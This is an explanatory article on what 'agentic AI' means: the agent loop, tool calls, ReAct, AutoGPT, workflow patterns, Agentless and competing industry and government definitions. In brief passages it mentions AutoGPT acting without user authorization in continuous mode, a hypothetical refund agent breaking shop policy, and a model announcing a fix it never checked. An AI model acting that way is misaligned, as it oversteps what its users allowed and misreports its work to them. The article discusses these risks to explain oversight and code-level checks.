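# What "agentic AI" means in practice: language models, workflows and harnesses

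## From a language model to a system that acts

"Agentic AI" is a loose label for software in which a language model does more than answer questions. It usually means a language model combined with a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back to it. Such a system can search the web, edit files or run other programs with little human input between steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software, are familiar examples. People also use the label for fixed sequences of model calls, or for almost any product that is supposed to replace an employee.

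### One call to a language model

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens in a single call to the model behind Codex. Software converts the input text, or prompt, into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens from these, and software turns the new tokens back into text. Engineers call this step inference. When the output ends, the model does nothing until a program calls it again.

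A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. A call does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so the model has no record that the call took place. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the program behind it sends the start again. Developers who build on Anthropic's models have to send the full conversational history themselves with every request, according to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*. OpenAI offers an option to keep the history on its servers, though Bolin explains that Codex does not use it. Even with that option, the model still receives the history as input.

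Everything that should influence an answer therefore has to fit into one call, whose maximum size is called the context window. Engineers measure the window in tokens (1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words), and both the input and the model's output count toward it. In the standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, the computation grows with the square of the window's length, as van Duijn and colleagues note, so a window twice as long needs about four times the computation.

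### Tool calls and the agent loop

A model that only produces text cannot open a file or run a program. Tool calls get around this by convention. The developer puts a list of tools in the prompt, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. Codex, for example, has a tool called "shell" that runs commands on the user's computer. Instead of an ordinary answer, the model can then write a structured request, which in simplified form looks like this:

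```
{ "name": "shell",
  "arguments": { "command": "pytest", "workdir": "/home/ana/shop" },
  "call_id": "call_1" }
```

This is still only text, so a separate program has to read it, run the command (`pytest` runs the tests of a project written in Python) and place the output in the next prompt. The identifier ties each result to its request. Anthropic's format is nearly the same, and its *Handle tool calls* lists the fields as id, name and input. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's computers. In both cases, the model only makes the request, and the program that receives it can refuse it or ask a person first.

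Repeating this exchange gives the agent loop:

```
transcript = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
repeat at most max_steps times:
    reply = model(transcript)
    append reply to transcript
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(call) if permitted(call) else "refused"
        append result to transcript
return "step limit reached"
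```

Only the third line involves the model. The rest is ordinary code, the core of what developers now usually call a harness.

Suppose a small project has eight tests, one of which fails, and a user types "Fix the failing test". The run below is invented, but its steps follow the cycle that Bolin describes.

| Call | New in the input | What the model writes | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
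| 1 | Instructions, the description of the shell tool, the user's task | A request to run `pytest` | Runs the tests. Seven pass and one fails: the project's code gives February 2024 28 days, and the test expects 29 |
| 2 | The test output | A request to print the file `dates.py` | Prints the file |
| 3 | The source code, which gives February 28 days in every year | A request to run a command that replaces the faulty line with a leap-year rule | Changes the file; the command prints nothing |
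| 4 | An empty result | A request to run `pytest` again | Runs the tests. All eight pass |
| 5 | The new test output | A message: February now has 29 days in leap years, and all tests pass | Finds no tool call, shows the message to the user and stops |

The user wrote one sentence, and the program called the model five times. Each call included everything from the previous calls, so the fifth input contained the original task, the model's four earlier requests and their results. If the steps are of similar length, the total text sent during a run grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bolin acknowledges this growth in Codex and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. A long enough run would fill the context window.

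The run ended because the model wrote a message with no tool call. This is the normal stopping condition in Codex, and the message may be a question to the user rather than a report of success. The pseudocode does not check whether the test passes, so the loop would also have stopped if the model had skipped its fourth request and announced a fix right after the edit. Software can also stop the loop itself, as `max_steps` does here. For example, when a model uses Anthropic's server tools, the loop on Anthropic's side has an iteration limit. A run that reaches the limit is returned marked as unfinished, and the developer can send the conversation again to let the model continue.

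### Older meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" is much older than language models. AI researchers in the 1990s used it for a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of some goal, a definition wide enough to cover everything from a thermostat to a human. Even then, the definition did not settle what an agent was. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, quotes a 1994 survey in which Michael Wooldridge reported the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other AI researchers.

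Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has a simpler and more exact definition of an agent. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes an agent in this sense as a function from observations to actions. Each action changes the environment, which supplies the next observation.

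Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote out the version of this that fits language models. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is the whole history so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In the failing-test example, o₁ is the user's task and the instructions, a₁ is the request to run `pytest`, and o₂ is the test output. The context cₜ is the transcript. A model without memory can serve as the policy because the policy depends only on cₜ, which the program supplies at every step.

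The example fits less well with definitions of an agent that require learning. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy. In the example, the model's parameters never changed, and its later requests reflected earlier results only because the transcript now included them.

### ReAct and AutoGPT

Many developers first met the loop in the form used by ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), which researchers at Princeton and Google released in October 2022. Its one formal change to the scheme above was to enlarge the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all text. An action from L is called a "thought". It doesn't affect the environment or return an observation; it only adds text to the context for the next step. In practice, the model wrote a thought, then an action, then received an observation,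 and the cycle repeated.

The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without further training. The prompt included a handful of worked examples written by people. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, where each question draws on two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% of the questions correctly. The same set-up without thoughts scored 25.7%, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step but cannot search, scored 29.4%. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% without thoughts and 56.3% for chain of thought. Access to Wikipedia alone thus did not consistently improve accuracy. The best scores on both tests came from combinations that switched between ReAct and a majority vote over many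 chains of thought.

The team's reading of 200 sample runs on HotpotQA helps explain the mixed result. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, against 16% for chain of thought. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from useless search results. In their combined method, the researchers capped ReAct runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because more steps brought no improvement.

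ReAct did far better on tasks that consist of acting. It beat earlier systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game, and by 10 on WebShop, a test of navigating a shopping site. Its prompt contained one or two examples, while the earlier systems had trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand tasks. The cause of the gain is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and finds that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could disrupt it. On this account, Yao and colleagues were wrong to credit the gain to the interleaved thoughts. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of why prompting works, but it matters less for the loop, since a model in a text game has to act and read the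 outcome whether or not it writes down its thoughts.

Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, later spelled AutoGPT, brought the idea to a wide public. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it in March 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was billed as able to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Weng (2023), in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, reproduced the instructions that the program sent to the model. They listed twenty commands, including searching Google, writing a file, running Python code, sending a tweet and starting another GPT agent. The last command, `task_complete`, shut the program down. Every reply had to contain a set of "thoughts", including a plan and some self-criticism, followed by one command. Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, identifies this format as ReAct's. Because the context window was limited, the instructions also warned that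 short-term memory held only about 4,000 words and that the model should save important information to files immediately.

The instructions also told the model to decide everything "independently without seeking user assistance". By default, however, the program stopped after each action and waited for the user to type "y". Users could approve several steps in advance or switch to a "continuous mode". Significant Gravitas advised against continuous mode because the program might run forever or do things the user would not have authorized. The same model with the same instructions could therefore run with close supervision or none, depending on a software setting.

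AutoGPT did not work very well. It was expensive and often got stuck in loops, and its developers called it an experiment rather than a finished product. Weng found that much of its code parsed the model's replies, since models of the time made formatting errors and sometimes ignored instructions. Current interfaces deliver a tool call as a separate structured object, so a harness no longer has to extract it from prose. Training a model on the format can matter as well. In tests on PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four methods with prompting alone, but the best after the researchers trained the models on 3,000 successful runs.

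The cycle has hardly changed. Bolin describes it as the core of every AI agent, including Codex, and Hugging Face traces the loop in today's language-model agents back to the one in reinforcement learning. Willison had avoided the word "agent" for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He settled on a definition that would also cover AutoGPT: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

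In the failing-test run, a person set the goal, and the model chose to read `dates.py` and when to stop. The harness carried out every action and could have refused any of them. Without the harness, the same model would only have returned one piece of text. A programmer could also have written a workflow, a script that always runs the tests, prints the file, asks the model for a correction and runs the tests again. The file might have ended up the same, but the model would have chosen none of the steps. Which part of such a system should be called "agentic"?

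## Who chooses the next step: workflows and agents

Both versions of the repair, the loop and the script, count as agentic in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. Some customers they had met used "agent" for systems that work independently for long periods, and others used it for software that follows a prescribed process. The guide calls all of these "agentic systems", though other organizations define the word differently. It divides them into workflows, in which "predefined code paths" connect the models and tools, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use.

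In ReAct's notation, an agent chooses its next action aₜ based on the context so far, cₜ, using the policy π(aₜ | cₜ). In a workflow, a programmer has already specified what follows each step, and the model supplies the content. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the model makes decisions within its own step but doesn't control the overall route.

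Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to start with the simplest design that works, which is often a single model call with some retrieved documents and a few examples. Workflows and agents usually cost more and take longer.

### Five workflow patterns

The guide describes five kinds of workflow that Anthropic had seen in use. They leave very different amounts to the model.

Prompt chaining splits a task into a fixed series of calls, each of which receives the output of the one before. A company might have a model outline a document, check the outline against some criteria, and then have the model write the full text. The code fixes the order of the steps and can place a check, or gate, between them, while the model determines only what each text contains. Each call is easier than the whole task, but running several calls takes longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out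 that gates catch errors before later steps build on them. However, gates catch only the errors they test for, so an outline can meet every criterion and still misunderstand the topic, and the finished document will repeat that misunderstanding.

With routing, a first call sorts each request into one of several categories. The developer writes the categories and the steps that follow each one, and the model or an ordinary classifier picks the category. This lets the developer improve the prompt for technical questions without making the answers to billing questions worse, or send easy questions to a cheaper model. The weak point is the first call, because a misclassified request may get a good answer to the wrong question. A request that belongs in two categories also causes trouble, even if the model understands it, because it can be sent to only one.

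Parallelization runs several calls at once and combines the results in code. In sectioning, the developer divides the work in advance. For example, one call answers a user while another screens the message for inappropriate content. This goes wrong when the parts depend on each other, because no call has access to the others' work. In voting, several calls do the same job and the program counts the answers. If three calls each misjudge a piece of code 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. Voting hardly helps if the same misleading comment in the code causes all three calls to misjudge it.

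An evaluator-optimizer workflow uses one model call to write a draft and another to criticize it, and repeats both until the second call approves the draft. Literary translation is one of the guide's examples. The code sets the order of the calls and usually a maximum number of rounds, while the model judges whether the draft is good enough to stop. Schluntz and Zhang recommend the pattern when the criteria are clear, a person's feedback would demonstrably improve the draft, and a model can give that kind of feedback. If the model can't, the loop either approves bad drafts or keeps rewriting acceptable ones.

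The remaining pattern, orchestrator-workers, is harder to classify as either a workflow or an agent. A central model receives a task, breaks it into subtasks, hands them to other model calls and merges the results. This suits work whose parts nobody can list beforehand, such as a code change that may affect two files or twenty. The code fixes only the sequence of planning, working and merging, while the central model determines how many calls to make and what each is for. It can leave out a necessary subtask or give two workers jobs that lead to incompatible changes.

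Anthropic classifies this pattern as a workflow, although no programmer wrote the path that a particular run takes. It remains a workflow because the orchestrator plans only once and can't change course after seeing a worker's result. AWS's *Agentic AI*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes a system that removes this limit by adding a model call. A model writes a task list, a series of ReAct agents works through it, and the added call decides whether the result is sufficient or the list needs more tasks. AWS calls this a hybrid with a high degree of agency. If the orchestrator can also freely choose the next step after every result, handing out a subtask is just another tool call, and the system is an agent loop.

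### A refund email, handled three ways

Suppose an online shop receives this email: "The kettle from order 1001 arrived with a cracked lid. Please refund it, and cancel order 1002, which hasn't shipped yet." The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. This example and all its numbers are illustrative.

A fixed pipeline for refunds could look like this:

```
fields = model("Extract the order number and the reason", email)
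order  = look_up(fields.order_number)
if order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    refund(order)
    outcome = "refunded"
else:
    outcome = "refused"
send(model("Write a reply", email, outcome))
```

The program has two paths, each with two model calls. It refunds the first kettle and ships the second, because the programmer didn't write a step for cancelling an order. The reply may even include a promise to cancel the second kettle, since the model that writes it receives the email as input.

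A router adds a model call at the start that labels the email as a refund, a cancellation, a delivery question or something else. The refund branch is the pipeline above. The cancellation branch also has two paths, because it checks whether the order has shipped. Delivery questions get a standard lookup and reply, and everything else goes to a person, which makes six paths in total. This email fits two labels, and if the model picks "refund", the second kettle still ships. The developer could allow several labels and run the branches one after another. That would work for this email, but not for a customer who writes "cancel the second kettle only if you can't send me a new lid", unless someone has also written a branch for that case.

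In an agent loop, the model receives the email and six tools: look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund, cancel an order, send a reply and pass the case to a person. It might look up both orders, read the policy, refund one order, cancel the other, send a reply and stop. If it requests one tool at a time, this takes seven model calls. With six tools and a limit of eight tool calls, the number of possible sequences is 6 + 6² + … + 6⁸, or about two million, not counting the different order numbers and messages the model could put into each call. Nearly all of these are absurd and will never occur, but the developer can't tell in advance which of the others will.

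| | Fixed pipeline | Router | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible paths | 2 | 6 | About 2 million tool sequences |
| Model calls for this email | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Typical failure | Ignores the cancellation | Picks one of two correct labels | Refunds before reading the policy, or refunds both orders |
| How to check it | Test both paths and the extracted fields | Test six paths and measure labelling errors on past emails | Run many emails repeatedly; inspect the logs and the final state of the orders |

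Only the agent loop can handle both requests without changes to the program, but it is also the only version in which the model could issue a refund that breaks the rules. IBM's *agentic workflow decision guide* warns against relying on a prompt to prevent this, because words like "never" and "always" influence a model's output but don't guarantee that it will comply. A safer design puts the 30-day rule inside the refund tool, where ordinary code can reject the request whatever the model writes. That check would still miss some errors, such as a refund for the wrong kettle. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) recommends extra checks for cases in which the customer's instructions, the company's records, its policies and changes to an account all interact, as they do on a small scale in the kettle email.

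Errors in an agent loop are also harder to trace. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for businesses, explains that when an agent misbehaves, developers need to see what was in the model's context at each decision, not just a conventional error report.

Anthropic's earlier guide mentions refund requests as an example of routing, which is a type of workflow. In an appendix, it also calls customer support a natural fit for agents, since conversations are open-ended and tools can issue refunds. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on retail customer service in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They gave the same model and tools to a ReAct loop and to a hand-built workflow, in which a model call chose between several preset procedures. The loop succeeded on 56% of the test cases and cost $7.03 per hundred cases, while the workflow succeeded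 on 52% and cost $4.75, so a shop might reasonably choose either.

### Agentless

In mid-2024, the most prominent systems for repairing software with language models were agent loops. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the loops were necessary. They built a pipeline in which the model never decides what happens next, and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from real Python projects. For each problem, a system receives the project's code and a description of the issue, and has to produce a patch (a set of code changes) that resolves the issue.

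The pipeline first locates the bug. It gives the model, GPT-4o, a tree of the project's file names and prompts it to list suspicious files, and a text-similarity search adds others. The model then selects the relevant classes and functions from an outline of the top three files that shows only their headers. Finally, it receives the full code of its selection and lists the places to edit. The pipeline samples this last step four times and requests ten patches for each set of places, 40 in all. To choose among them, it has the model write tests that reproduce the reported bug. It runs the project's existing tests and then the best new test, drops the patches that do worse, and submits the most common remaining patch.

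Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent, an agent loop with special commands for searching and editing files, solved 18.3% with the same model, at $2.53. No open-source agent did better than Agentless, although the best closed commercial system reached 43.0%. Xia and colleagues argued that agents of the time were easily confused by the many actions open to them. A run could take 30 or 40 turns, and one wrong step could cause errors in all the later ones.

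But their comparison changed more than who chose the steps. Agentless also made 40 attempts at each bug and had a procedure for picking one, which is easy to add to a fixed pipeline. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much extra attempts can matter. They trained a model for a pipeline modelled on Agentless and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The model solved 48.0% with one patch and one test per problem, and 60.4% with 40 of each. After further training on 5,000 recorded agent runs, it solved 48.6% in an agent loop with a single attempt, almost the same as the pipeline's 48.0%.

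The selection step was also limited by unreliable tests. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of these tests passed when run on the developers' own fix. When no patch passed the new test, the program fell back on the project's existing tests.

Agentless's advantage over agent loops shrank as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-4o, Agentless scored 38.8% and SWE-agent 23.2%. With the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless scored 50.8%, and OpenHands, an open-source agent with a larger set of tools, scored 53.0%. A loop of about 100 lines called mini-SWE-agent later reached 82.6% with GPT-5.5, which shows that a very simple loop no longer gets lost in the way that Xia and colleagues described. It doesn't show that a pipeline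 would do worse with GPT-5.5, because the results come from different teams with different settings and the collection has no Agentless score for that model. The survey on agentic environments still cites Agentless as evidence that a fixed pipeline beats dynamic planning at fixing bugs, which is out of date as a general claim.

Pipelines like Agentless are also used to train models. Each step is a single question whose answer a program can often grade, whereas a long agent run may earn its only reward at the end. Yang and colleagues therefore train a model in the pipeline first, where it learns to find and repair faulty code. The model then applies these skills in an agent loop, where it chooses its own steps. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also reports that training in an Agentless-style set-up improved its model's results in agent loops.

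### When fixed pipelines still win

The retail test was one of 19 tasks in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, and the overall result was different. The hand-built workflows averaged 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the ReAct loops averaged 0.56. The workflows cost $0.70 per hundred examples, compared with $1.66 for the loops. They scored higher on 12 tasks, often where a known calculation or set of rules applied. They scored 0.75 on questions about financial reports, compared with 0.32 for the loops, and 0.50 on tax problems, compared with 0.15.

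This is better evidence than the bug-fixing results because the model (DeepSeek-V3.1) and the tools stayed the same. But the researchers had spent about six weeks working out a good procedure for each task and writing it into the workflow code, while the loops received a default prompt and had to find a procedure themselves. The workflows therefore had two possible advantages, knowing the right steps and having code enforce them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

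The first may account for much of the gap. When the researchers tuned a prompt for a single model call with no tools, its average rose from 0.47 to 0.56, level with the ReAct loop, and much of the gain came from instructions that suggested a procedure. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) tested conversations that follow a known procedure and found that, with a leading model (Claude Sonnet), controlling the steps from outside brought no benefit and did measurable harm. The finding covers only conversations. The paper allows that outside control may still help smaller models, systems that combine several models, and tasks that change databases or files, such as issuing a refund.

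Speed is a firmer reason to use fixed code, especially for recurring work. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a 67-step job on a company's computing cluster that a workflow program finished in under 45 seconds. The job would take an estimated 30 to 60 minutes if a model decided each step, mostly because each decision adds one to five seconds and some steps repeat hundreds of times. Nobody ran that version, but the estimate is plausible.

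An agent can also find the procedure that a workflow then repeats. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes such a system for network failures at Microsoft Azure. An agent investigates each new kind of incident, and a human must approve any change. Once at least ten runs have succeeded and at least 90% of them followed the same sequence of actions, the system turns that sequence into a workflow in which the model only interprets or classifies information. After at least 50 more successes and a human review, ordinary code can replace the model entirely. Over eight months, the share of incidents that code handled alone rose from zero to about 45%. Workflows that still used the model handled another 30%, and agents handled the remaining 25%. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled.

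These figures come from one organization, without a control group, and they depend on incidents that repeat. Malik also describes a fixed procedure that failed because its code couldn't read a command's output after a firmware update changed the format. The system moved the procedure back to the mixed form, where a model could read the new format, and returned it to plain code after a series of clean runs.

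Companies seem to value this kind of control. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found that 16 relied on predefined workflows. One insurance system always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then searched for risks, and the model worked freely within each stage. In a separate survey of deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams gave reliability and human oversight as their main reasons. The data come from April to November 2025 and over-represent the researchers' professional networks, so the exact shares may not hold for the more capable models of late 2026. They also show what teams chose but not whether another design would have worked better.

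Guo and colleagues conclude that pipelines can win when the goal is narrow and a program can check the result. Whether a program can check the result doesn't separate pipelines from agents well, because Anthropic gives automatic tests as a reason to use agents for coding. An agent can run the tests, read the errors and try again. It matters more whether someone can write down the steps before seeing the case. The tax rules are known in advance, but a bug may be in a file that nobody expected.

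### A line or a scale?

The best argument for distinguishing workflows from agents is practical. A developer can read a workflow's code and find every order in which its steps can occur. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), which is about supercomputers, explains why this isn't possible for an agent, whose graph of steps "is therefore not fully specified before execution" and takes shape as the model acts and replans. Someone who has to reserve computing time or approve a system for handling refunds therefore can't treat the two alike.

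*LLM-as-Code* (2026) makes this a principle: repetition, branching and stopping should stay in code, because when a model chooses the next step, the program's path is a sample from a probability distribution. The paper treats letting a model control them as a category error. That seems too strong, since a router's label is also sampled from a distribution, and a fixed rule can be wrong every time, as it would be for the customer with two kettles.

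The argument for treating agency as a scale is based on the systems engineers build. AWS holds that "agency exists on a spectrum", and Microsoft places most real applications between a single agent that decides everything and a pipeline with no model at all. Bug-fixing systems alone cover the whole range. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes Agentless, which follows fixed phases, and mini-SWE-agent, where the model has only a command line and composes everything else itself. It also describes RepairAgent, where the model picks its own actions but a finite-state machine (a set of stages with rules for moving between them) limits the tools available at each stage.

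The same instruction can constrain a model more or less strongly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) discusses FlowAgent, which follows a written procedure with two sets of controls. One advises the model before it acts, and the other can reject an action the model proposes. FlowAgent's developers disabled each set in turn, which changed how much freedom the model had while it followed the same procedure on the same task.

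The scale describes whole systems better than the line does. A system contains many decisions, including which tool to use, whether to repeat a step and when to stop, and a developer can assign each one to code or to the model. The line is still useful for a single decision, which either a programmer has settled in advance or the model makes, perhaps from a short list of options. In mini-SWE-agent, the model chooses both the next action and when to finish, so the system is an agent by almost any definition. In Agentless, the model chooses neither. An orchestrator that plans once and never sees the results in time to change the plan is somewhere between the two, and a list of the decisions it can make is more informative than the label "workflow" or "agent".

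## How companies, researchers and governments have used "agentic"

The idea that agency comes in degrees is older than most of the products that companies now call agentic. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, proposed such a scale a month before AutoGPT appeared, in a paper about algorithms in general. They declined to say which systems are agents. Instead, they listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

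- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

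Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, then finds and reads the papers itself. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to do so.

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agentic" to counter the view that the people who design software fully control what it does. A developer who specifies a task but not a method can cause harm without making a programming mistake. Critics had already called AI agency a myth that hides the people responsible for a system. Chan and colleagues share this worry but treat agency and responsibility as separate matters. For example, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring even though the employee caused the harm.

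OpenAI published a similar scale later in 2023, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They call the quantity "agenticness" and divide it into the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can handle, its ability to adapt to the unexpected, and how reliably it achieves its goals with little supervision. They see no clear line between "agents" and GPT-4.

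AutoGPT would rate differently on the two scales. In continuous mode, it pursued an open-ended goal through a long chain of actions that nobody approved, so it rates high on most of Chan and colleagues' characteristics. It also often got stuck, so it scores badly on Shavit and colleagues' criterion of reliably achieving goals. They describe agenticness as distinct from performance on a given task, but their components make the two hard to separate.

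### Ng's "agentic workflows"

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, popularized "agentic" among developers in 2024. In March, in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (Ng, 2024), he compared the usual way of prompting a language model to asking someone to write an essay from start to finish without using backspace. An agent workflow would let the model outline the essay, search the web if necessary, write a draft, look for weak arguments and revise.

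Ng's main evidence came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of them in one attempt and GPT-4 solved 67.0%, but GPT-3.5 in an agent loop solved up to 95.1%. This suggests that, at least on problems of this kind, adding a loop could improve scores more than moving to the next generation of model. Ng's team collected the results from several research groups, and 95.1% was the highest, so it isn't an estimate of what a typical loop adds.

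A week later, in The Batch's *One agent for many worlds* (2024), Ng described an agentic workflow as one that prompts the model several times so that it can build up to a better result step by step. This definition is broad enough to include a script that always asks for a draft, then a critique, then a revision, although the model chooses none of the steps.

Andrew Ng deliberately set a low bar for calling a system "agentic". In his letter of June 12, 2024, *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, he recalled being drawn into arguments about whether particular systems counted as "agents". With the adjective, developers could call a system agentic to some degree and get on with building it, without first having to decide whether it was an agent. Ng thought machine learning had grown partly because nobody in the field dismissed a method as "not machine learning", whereas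 some statistics departments had dismissed machine learning as not really statistics.

He also noticed that mainly technical people used "agentic" ("for now!"), so an article containing it was less likely to be "marketing fluff". Seventeen days later, the technology news site SiliconANGLE published *Gen AI is passé. Enter the age of agentic AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2024), which argued that generative AI had fallen short of the hype and that agentic AI would deliver the business value.

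### The boom of 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a system that controls a web browser, to subscribers paying $200 a month, and called it its first agent. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently", according to Willison's *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*. OpenAI released a code library for building agents in March and a product called "ChatGPT agent" in July. Willison considered the library close to the idea of tools in a loop, and described ChatGPT agent as a browser automation system. He called OpenAI the largest source of confusion he knew of about the word "agent".

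Other companies weren't much clearer. At an Anthropic conference in May, speakers used "agents" dozens of times before one of them, Hannah Moran, defined them as "models using tools in a loop". The same month, the French company Mistral described agents as autonomous systems that plan, use tools and carry out steps toward a goal. Willison translated this as "a system prompt plus a bundle of tools running in a loop".

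*The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) collects more examples. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, defined an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". This definition covers the router in the kettle example, since the model picks the branch. The news site VentureBeat defined agents as "software that can reason and perform specific business tasks using generative AI", which could describe almost any business product with a model in it.

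According to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), Salesforce and Oracle were investing billions in agents. In August, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) warned software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agentic AI or risk falling behind.

### Tools in a loop, or independent work

Two kinds of definition had emerged by the autumn of 2025. The one Willison adopted in September, "tools in a loop to achieve a goal", describes how a system is built, so an engineer can check whether a system meets it by reading the code. "To achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison deliberately left out who sets the goal, because one model can set it for another. He also saw no need to require memory, because the transcript serves as short-term memory and a developer can add long-term memory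 as another tool.

In October, OpenAI's press materials for its developer conference defined an agent by its result, as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". Willison added this to his collection and complained that the company continued "to muddy the waters". The definition doesn't mention tools or a loop, or specify how much work or independence is enough. But it does cover what a customer usually wants to know, which is whether the system can do the work on its own. Willison's definition doesn't cover this, because a model that calls a broken tool five times and gives up has still run tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

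This difference led to a disagreement that month about when agents would arrive. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in an interview that people should think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern". He thought Claude and Codex could not yet fill that role, partly because they didn't keep learning on the job, and that fixing this would take about a decade. Willison had declared 2025 the year of agents the day before. He agreed that agents which learn continually and replace people would not arrive in 2025, but he thought coding agents that were good at running tools in a loop already had. Their timelines differed mostly because they defined "agent" differently, but they also disagreed about how useful coding agents were. Karpathy had found them unhelpful on an unusual project of his own.

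Cloud companies also disagree about what "agentic" means. AWS gives the example of a program in which a model classifies each incoming document as simple or complex and uses tool calls to send it down the right path. AWS counts this as an agentic system with a low degree of agency because it makes decisions through tool calls, even though its code paths are largely fixed. According to IBM's *What are agentic workflows?*, "a workflow is not agentic if it does not consist of an AI agent", and an agent has to design its own workflow. IBM's "agentic workflow" is thus what Anthropic calls an agent, while Ng's includes scripts that Anthropic would call workflows.

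In 2026, definitions based on how a system is built began to list its parts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model with a harness and a scaffold, which let it plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It treats autonomy as a separate quantity that approval checkpoints can raise or lower, so a system with this loop is still an agent even if it needs permission for every action.

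### Governments write their own definitions

The UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, defines agentic AI as systems "composed of agents that can behave and interact autonomously" to achieve their objectives. In its example, an ordinary online shop's software creates an order, takes payment and sends the goods in a sequence fixed by programmers. An agentic version chooses from a set of capabilities, and might compare prices or place a back order. The guidance also describes a less flexible arrangement, called orchestration, in which a central controller runs the usual steps in their usual sequence because the system has no need to work out "what is already well known". The system chooses only which function carries out each step.

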